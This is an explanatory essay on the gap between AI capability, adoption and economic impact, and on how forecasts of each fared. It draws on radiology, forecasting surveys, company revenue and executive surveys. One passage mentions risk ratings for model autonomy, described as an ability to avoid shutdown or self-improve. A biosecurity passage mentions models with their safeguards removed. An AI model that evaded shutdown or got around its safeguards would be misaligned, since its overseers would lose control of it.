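# Capability surprises versus adoption and economic-impact surprises in AI

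## How do capability, adoption and economic impact differ?

Capability is what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do when someone gives it a task and suitable tools and makes a serious attempt to draw out its ability. Adoption is whether people or firms use AI, and how intensively. Economic impact is the change in measured output, productivity, wages or employment that AI causes, and it depends on both capability and adoption. The three can diverge for years, but public debate tends to infer one from another, treating weak productivity figures as evidence of weak models, or an impressive demonstration as evidence of coming unemployment.

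### The radiologist forecast

Radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, has become the standard example of this confusion. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples) would do better than radiologists. According to The New Republic, he then added, "It might be 10 years," a deadline that passed in 2026.

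AI's ability to read medical images improved quickly. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* begins with CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Companies have since released products that outperform radiologists on standardized benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three quarters of all medical AI devices.

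Many hospitals adopted these tools but made limited use of them. A 2024 investigation cited by Mousa estimated that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in their practice. In Britain, three quarters of radiology departments used it in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier, but only 11% used it to draft reports, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*. Of the departments that did, only 24% said it reduced their workload, and no other use of AI in radiology did so for a higher share of departments. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that 82% of American hospitals that used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022 used just one or two products.

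Meanwhile, the number of practicing radiologists in the United States rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to researchers at Yale. The population also grew, so the number per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5 (AuntMinnie, *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*). The American College of Radiology reports 17.3% growth in the number of radiologists from 2014 to 2023. The labor market has stayed tight since. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports average pay of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. Even the Mayo Clinic, which has more than 250 AI models in use, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025).

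The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience for Hinton's 2016 statement, separates its prediction from its prescription. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task. But his advice to stop training radiologists was in effect a forecast about jobs, which depended on much that a computer scientist had no special reason to know. Hinton now largely agrees. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a Big Technology interview, he says he was wrong because doctors order more scans when scans get cheaper, and because he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did nothing but interpret scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but on a much slower schedule.

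Some rough arithmetic shows how much those two assumptions matter. Suppose that AI halves the time it takes to read a scan. If reading is the whole job and the number of scans stays fixed, hospitals need half as many radiologists. But a 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. Halving the reading time would therefore leave 82% of the original workload. If the number of cases also grows by 25%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports it did between 2018 and early 2025, and the other duties grow in step, the workload rises to 102.5% of the original and hospitals need slightly more radiologists. If reading were the whole job, as for Hinton's former student, the same growth in cases would leave only 62.5% of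 the original workload.

Headcounts alone do not measure AI's effect on the profession, however. The American population aged and more people gained health insurance, while the number of residency posts limited how many new radiologists could enter. AI may well have reduced the need for radiologists below what it would otherwise have been, and their number could still have risen. Rising pay and unfilled posts suggest only that any such reduction was small compared with the growth in demand. The forecast may also have slightly reduced the supply of radiologists. The physician writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's.

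### The chain from ability to economic impact

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) describe a "long causal chain" between an ability and its effects. Borrowing from older theories of how innovations spread, they divide it into methods, applications and adoption. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, gives an example from law: building a new language model is progress in methods, using the model to power a better legal research tool produces an application, and persuading large numbers of law firms to use the tool is adoption.

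The stages move at different speeds. A developer can improve a model and release it to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but users change their habits slowly, and organizations and laws may change more slowly still or not at all. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. For this reason they split adoption into early use by individuals and the later adaptation of institutions. In his lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches each stage with a kind of evidence: benchmarks for methods, studies of uplift (how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it) for applications, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for adaptation.

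To become a useful product, an AI system must be reliable, meaning that it consistently performs the tasks it is able to perform. Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Narayanan notes that a model can pass the bar exam, but answering bar exam questions is not a lawyer's job. In radiology, Mousa reports that a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, and that 38% of the 2024 models whose makers disclosed the number of test sites had been tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because the metal leaves bright streaks on the scan. Such errors cause trouble even when a model is better on average. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Knowable Magazine that AI will still make some mistakes that humans would not, so a radiologist has to evaluate its decisions.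 That presumably uses up some of the time saved.

Specialists disagree about how much of this reflects a shortfall in AI's ability. In a June 2025 comment that Willison reproduces, Narayanan knew of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI. Mousa stresses that a typical model answers one question about one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Both may be right, since AI could beat radiologists at every task researchers have tested while most of the work remains untested. In 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* replies that it is not ready to do so at any meaningful scale. Employment figures cannot settle the disagreement, because regulation would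 hold back even a fully capable system.

Regulation, payment rules and insurance all discourage hospitals from using AI to read scans without a physician. The FDA's requirements are much stricter for an imaging tool that works alone than for one that assists a physician, and the makers need fresh approval if they retrain it. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician performs the final one. Malpractice insurance contracts now often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and Mousa argues that hospitals cannot afford to let an algorithm sign reports without that cover. Better accuracy would help with some of these obstacles, but an insurance exclusion applies however accurate the software is.

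Even where nothing forbids a product, the number of people who use it is a poor measure of how much they use it. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, according to Narayanan's slides, but AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor put it as "deployment is not diffusion", where diffusion is the spread of adoption through an economy over time. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began to select them automatically. The kind of use also matters. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

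High adoption doesn't prove that a product is good either. In 1998 the FDA approved an early form of computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms, which had done well in trials, and from 2001 Medicare paid extra when radiologists used it. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that clinics using the software performed 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer, as Mousa recounts.

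The simplest way to get from AI use to economic impact is to multiply the share of work hours in which people use AI by the gain in output during those hours. In his slides, Narayanan converts 0.5% to 3.5% of hours into a rise in labor productivity (output per hour worked) of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implicitly assumes a 25% gain during the hours when people use AI. A technology can therefore help a lot where people use it but barely show up in aggregate productivity, a pattern seen with early computers and known as Solow's productivity paradox. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the parts of a workflow that AI speeds up are often not the bottlenecks.

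Higher productivity need not mean fewer jobs, because demand may grow. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs over the change. In the United States, imaging use per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

How closely other occupations will follow radiology depends on what kept AI from replacing radiologists. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. Their job was the most plainly at risk, and since it is doing well, people should be more confident about other jobs. The essay *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* replies that law and billing make radiology a special case. Patients could not legally buy any of the ten AI radiology products sampled at random for the essay, and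 only one had a billing code, which paid only in combination with human labor. The objection seems strong on this point, since a job protected by such rules is a poor test of the risk to jobs without them. But regulation does not explain the 36% of time radiologists spend reading scans, or the growth in scans, and many jobs share those features. Hinton now distinguishes between work with elastic demand, such as health care, and work with inelastic demand, such as answering calls about bills, where he expects AI to replace people.

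### What counts as a surprise

A surprise is the difference between an outcome and a stated forecast:

surprise = outcome − forecast

A surprise is upward if the outcome exceeded the forecast and downward if it fell short. This definition requires a forecast of a particular quantity by a particular date, and Hinton gave a date but did not quite specify the quantity. If "better than radiologists" means better on a benchmark for pneumonia, the outcome arrived four years early. If it means better across the whole range of scans in an ordinary hospital, five years was too short, and Katz and his critics dispute whether ten was enough. Hinton gave no number for jobs, but his advice to stop training radiologists implied that the profession would shrink. The actual number of radiologists was therefore an upward surprise for employment but a downward surprise for displacement, so the quantity has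 to be specified before anyone can say whether AI did more or less than expected.

An invented example separates the measures. Analysts forecast how an AI system for settling insurance claims will fare over two years.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test claims the system settles correctly | 60% | 85% | +25 points |
| Industry work hours in which staff use it | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
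| Resulting rise in industry output per hour | 1% | 1% | 0 |

The analysts expected staff to use the system in 20% of their hours and to gain 5% in those hours, for an overall gain of 1%. Staff instead gained 10% when they used the system, but used it in only 10% of their hours, so the overall gain was still 1%. A journalist who saw only the usage survey would call the system a disappointment, and an economist who saw only the output figures would conclude that the forecast was right. Neither would learn that the system had performed far better than expected on the claims themselves.

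A forecast can be right about AI's capabilities and wrong about its social effects. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what he expected AI to look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but judge that those about its social effects did not even get the direction right, which he conceded. GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which might seem to support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and interest in their work surged. They told the new sympathizers that this was a misunderstanding, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

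Separating capability from adoption and economic impact matters most for dangerous capabilities, those that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. If AI's economic effects have been small because models lack important abilities, that is some evidence that models lack the dangerous ones too. If the effects have been small because of insurance contracts, work habits and the small share of hours in which people use AI, a model might acquire a dangerous ability while economic statistics hardly moved. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, hold that risks, like benefits, arise at deployment. How much of the evidence of underwhelming AI concerns capability, rather than adoption or economic impact, and what does it imply about whether anyone would notice a dangerous ability in time?

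## Which way have forecasts of each been wrong?

Surveys rarely ask the same people about AI's capabilities, its revenue and the public's reaction to it. Starting in December 2024, the publication AI Digest invited people to forecast all three for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyze the 421 responses.

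The respondents seemed more likely than most people to expect too much of AI in a single year. AI Digest had recruited them mostly through X and its own newsletter. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

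Five of the questions concerned benchmarks. RE-Bench has open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code earns 0 and a solution by human experts earns 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in Python software, Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld covers simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Other questions covered the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as their country's most important problem.

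Respondents could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should have contained the outcome.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Kind | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Direction | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Capability | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost exact | 86.6% |
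| SWE-bench Verified | Capability | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Downward | 87.0% |
| Cybench | Capability | 35% | 62% | 82% | Upward | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | Capability | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Upward | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | Capability | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost exact | 76.5% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | Adoption | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Upward | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Downward | 73.0% |

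The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that models have recently become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect human-level AI soon, but more useful at the slower rate predicted by people who expect it late. If he is right, someone whose expectations fall in between should have underestimated capability and overestimated adoption. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports Patel, with revenue as a possible counterexample.

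In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Several came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since the summer of 2025. LEAP regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists, the general public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions.

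| Quantity | Kind | Forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Capability | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Upward |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming), end of 2026 | Capability | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Upward |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Capability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 | Upward |
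| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | Capability | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 | Upward |
| Share of US work done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Adoption | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Upward |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Adoption | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Upward |
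| Large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026 | Economic impact | None (most forecasters) | None | As forecast |

Todd's tally leans toward forecasts that were too low, partly because he made it in October 2026. He could already mark a December forecast as too low if AI had passed it, but he could not mark one as too high because AI still had two months to reach it. AI Digest scored its survey at the deadline, so its results are a fairer guide to the direction of the errors. But timing cannot explain misses as large as Todd's own on FrontierMath, or the results of the 2025 forecasts that he scored after the year had ended.

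### Capability

The AI Digest medians do not suggest that forecasters generally underestimate AI. The 40% forecast for FrontierMath in the table was nearly perfect, but partly by luck, because it combines two groups that erred in opposite directions. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the median respondent before the announcement had expected less than 24% for the end of 2025, so o3 beat that forecast before the year had begun. People who answered afterward expected a slightly higher score than the actual result.

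Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, and respondents' explanations suggest two mistakes. Some focused on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because evidence of strong hacking ability would bring scrutiny. Forecasting published scores partly means predicting what companies will choose to publish, and here they disclosed more than people expected.

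Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. They expected rapid gains because companies were training models specifically to do well on it, and because benchmark scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI considers both arguments sound and has no firm explanation for why scores fell short. Different models had solved a combined 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

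Small differences in these scores mean little. The RE-Bench outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on five of the seven problems, and another model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so a score from December measures something slightly different from the score that respondents started with. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and the share of intervals that contained the outcome may still be based on the lower figure.

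The survey also covered OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models, which under its 2023 Preparedness Framework were low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium in 2025, and 65% for model autonomy, which includes the ability to avoid shutdown or self-improve. Both ratings rose. The rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also rose, from medium to high, though the median respondent had given that only a 30% chance. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its framework in April 2025, so that forecast can't be scored.

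A 30% event is not very surprising on its own, but the three probabilities together were about as accurate as answering 50% every time, with a mean squared error of 0.26 against 0.25. Many respondents had argued that models would struggle to devise truly novel biological threats, and as far as Epoch AI's analyst knows, they were right. But OpenAI's definition of high risk also covered models that give meaningfully better help to people with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition.

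Forecasters less enthusiastic about AI missed by far more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month exercise with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, a month before the release of ChatGPT (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. On three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that models went on to achieve, while experts in the field had assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters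 had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about innovation does not explain these errors. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual participants were no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

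AI has not always advanced faster than experts predicted. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews a survey, taken about six years before ChatGPT, in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. It finds their timing about right overall. Yet Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, concludes that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Progress in those years could look on schedule or early, depending on which predictions it is compared with.

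The error in forecasts of FrontierMath scores depended heavily on the forecaster. The score reached about 40% at the end of 2025, as AI Digest's respondents had expected. Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. He gives two reasons for underestimating progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Second, he misread how benchmark scores grow. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just gained two points may soon gain ten.

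Hardly anyone foresaw how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate of when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that require new ideas. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

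Some forecasts went out of date almost as soon as people made them. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked forecasters for the longest software task that a model could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the testing organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

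In biology, more than in other fields, the direction of forecasting errors depends on what researchers measure. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 was that good in April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test.

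In the next study, forecasters erred in the opposite direction. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus in cells. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models, including some models with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference well within chance. Virologists made the largest error, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.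 Superforecasters predicted 16%, about three times the actual rate.

Experts therefore underestimated how well a model would answer questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much one would help beginners do that work. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it does not refute OpenAI's later rating of GPT-5.2. But the rating is a company's judgment of its own product, and a randomized trial is stronger evidence about uplift. After learning the results, most forecasters expected only modest change. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

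### Adoption

Revenue is treated here as a measure of adoption because it records what customers are willing to pay for AI, though it depends on prices as well as use. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue by more than they underestimated any benchmark score. Comparing growth is fairer than comparing raw values, because a test score cannot exceed 100% and revenue has no ceiling. Respondents expected the score on Cybench to rise by 27 points and it rose by 47, or 1.7 times as much. They expected the companies' revenue to rise by $11.3 billion and it rose by $25.7 billion, or 2.3 times as much. Their ranges for revenue also contained the outcome less often than their ranges for any other question.

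The survey itself caused part of this miss. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below $30.4 billion, and on that basis revenue grew 1.9 times as much as forecast. Epoch AI also considered whether respondents had confused annualized revenue with the total for the year. Of the 33 who explained their reasoning, nine clearly had the right quantity in mind, two had the wrong one, and the rest were vague.

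Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, did make that mistake but thinks it made no difference, having reached $17 billion by multiplying the starting figure by a plausible growth rate. Cotra's forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue, "the reverse of the conventional wisdom".

Revenue forecasts continued to be too low in 2026. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of exceptionally fast AI progress, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then, although Todd thinks events overall have moved at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Cotra's forecast of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined by December 2026 also looks low, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $100 billion by July. But forecasters may now have overcorrected. Todd forecast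 $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, and thinks this may turn out to be his only overoptimistic number.

The share of work done with AI also exceeded expectations. Revenue alone could not establish this, because it could come from a small number of heavy users. LEAP's experts predicted that generative AI would assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to a prediction-market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. The outcome for 2025 was 5.7%, over 40% more than forecast. The panel made its prediction during 2025, so it misjudged current use as much as future use. The difference was still only 1.7 percentage points, and more than 90% of work hours did not involve AI.

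Adoption did disappoint some people, notably those who believed AI companies' leaders. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might that year "join the workforce and materially change the output of companies". Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes this prediction with its original "may". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts it as a miss, along with the claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The site collects the loudest predictions it can find, so its reported success rate of one in five doesn't show how accurate company leaders are in general. Todd thinks company leaders are a little too optimistic, because what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

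The leaders have been wrong about capability as well as adoption. The Ledger also marks as wrong Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Amodei has said AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027", a deadline that is more than a year away.

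Patel's formula therefore fails as a general rule. Capability exceeded superforecasters' forecasts, came close to what AI Digest's enthusiasts expected, and fell short of Musk's claim. Adoption exceeded forecasts for revenue and hours of use but fell short of Altman's prediction about agents. The two adoption results are compatible because revenue rises as soon as a customer subscribes, while a company's output changes only after its staff have reorganized their work around the tool. The accuracy of forecasts about agents in the workforce therefore depends partly on predicting that reorganization.

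Public concern is separate from adoption, since people can use a technology heavily without ranking it among their country's main problems. Some respondents who forecast 5% or more thought job losses and worries about AI safety would push AI up the list. They were wrong partly because they misjudged how much economic damage the public would see by the end of 2025.

### Economic impact

Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that there has been none. On this evidence, small effects are a downward surprise only for the minority who predicted large ones. But this is a weak test, because Todd's own prediction that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while" included no figure and was compatible with a wide range of outcomes.

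Precise forecasts of AI's economic impact exist, but nobody can score them yet. The most detailed come from a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026. The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private projections of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

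The economists made these modest forecasts even though they thought substantial progress in AI was likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that they gave a 47% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can, among other things, run partly autonomous laboratories and complete programming tasks that take a person five days. They gave another 14% to a faster scenario in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive. Even in the faster scenario, they expected growth of around 4%. They expected the share of adults working or seeking work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or some 10 million lost jobs.

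Other economic forecasts will not resolve for years. The 2022 tournament included questions about labor force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP from software and information services, both in 2030. Another question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.75%, and the five AI experts in Hadshar's comparison put it at 25%. On Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, the median community prediction is that American employment will grow by 1% by 2027, then fall to 0.5% below its starting level in 2030 and 4% below in 2035. *2025 in AI predictions* finds a cluster of people who predict very large effects of some kind by 2030.

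Some of these questions will be awkward to score even then because, as with radiologists, AI's share of any change cannot be determined from total employment alone. An early LEAP question about scenarios of AI progress had a different flaw. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the answers mixed beliefs about how fast AI would progress with beliefs about how accurately a panel would judge that progress, so readers could not treat the answers as plain probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the question but maintained that its main findings stood.

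Forecasters have been raising their expectations of AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI's abilities most in the 2022 tournament, raised their average about twice as much, but this revision is not yet evidence of any economic effect. Economists expect much more capable AI by 2030 alongside growth of 2.5%, so very capable systems in an ordinary-looking economy would match their forecasts.

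## What do the disappointing business and economic figures measure?

Most figures cited as evidence that AI has disappointed come from company surveys, payroll records and national accounts. They measure whether firms use AI, whether managers have noticed a change, and whether output per worker has risen. Collecting and publishing them takes months, so many of those circulating in late 2026 reflect work done with models from 2025 or earlier.

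### What executives report

Perhaps the best-known figure is in the headline of Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same figure from a survey of senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives reported no effect on labor productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all.

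This is a good survey. Central banks sponsored it in three of the four countries, which helps to reach real executives, and the American and British panels' reports of sales and employment have tracked national totals for a decade. But executives can report their sales more reliably than AI's effect on them. The survey defined labor productivity as sales per employee. A firm can look up that figure but has no record of what it would have been without AI.

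The answer options were also coarse. Executives could choose a rise or fall of more than 5%, a rise or fall of less than 5%, or no impact. Yotzov and colleagues counted the large changes as 7.5% and the small ones as 2.5%, which gave an average productivity gain of 0.29% over the three years. The average would be roughly the same if one firm in nine had gained 2.5% and the rest nothing. An executive whose staff had become 0.5% more productive could easily have answered "no impact", because few managers could notice such a small change in their sales. If every firm had gained 0.5% and every executive had answered that way, the measured average would have been zero.

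The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, about 2.3%. Even so, 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity at their own firm. American employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

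Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 American financial executives at almost the same time and found larger effects. Judging by the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI, it raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025. When executives estimated the gain in labor productivity directly, the average was 1.8%, according to the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*. The first figure is at least twice the gain that American executives in the four-country survey attributed to AI over three years, and the second is more than six times that gain.

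Baslandze and colleagues think the direct estimates were higher because revenue takes time to respond and doesn't yet reflect improvements in quality. That is plausible, but the same gap would appear if executives overrated their new tools. All the estimates are small, and none is precise enough to show whether the true gain was 0.1% or 1% a year.

The spending was also small. The median firm in the survey had 118 employees and planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. Most of that spending goes on subscriptions, services and training. Both surveys therefore mainly cover ordinary companies that have bought some licenses, and provide little evidence about the few that have rebuilt their work around AI.

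### Why estimates of adoption differ more than tenfold

Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. For example, the U.S. Census Bureau found that 5% of American businesses used AI in February 2024, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% of organizations in 2025. People who think AI is spreading slowly tend to cite the Census Bureau's survey, whose question has changed twice.

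The bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. From September 2023 it asked whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate jumped to about 18%. A furniture maker that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one without changing how it used AI.

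The second change was to the survey's wording. Willison's (2026) *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* reports that, under an executive order, the survey has asked since October 19, 2026 whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI", adding that this was formerly called AI. The new name seems to have made little difference. A table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 24.6% for the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0%. The 25.0% figure covers the two weeks to November 1, 2026.

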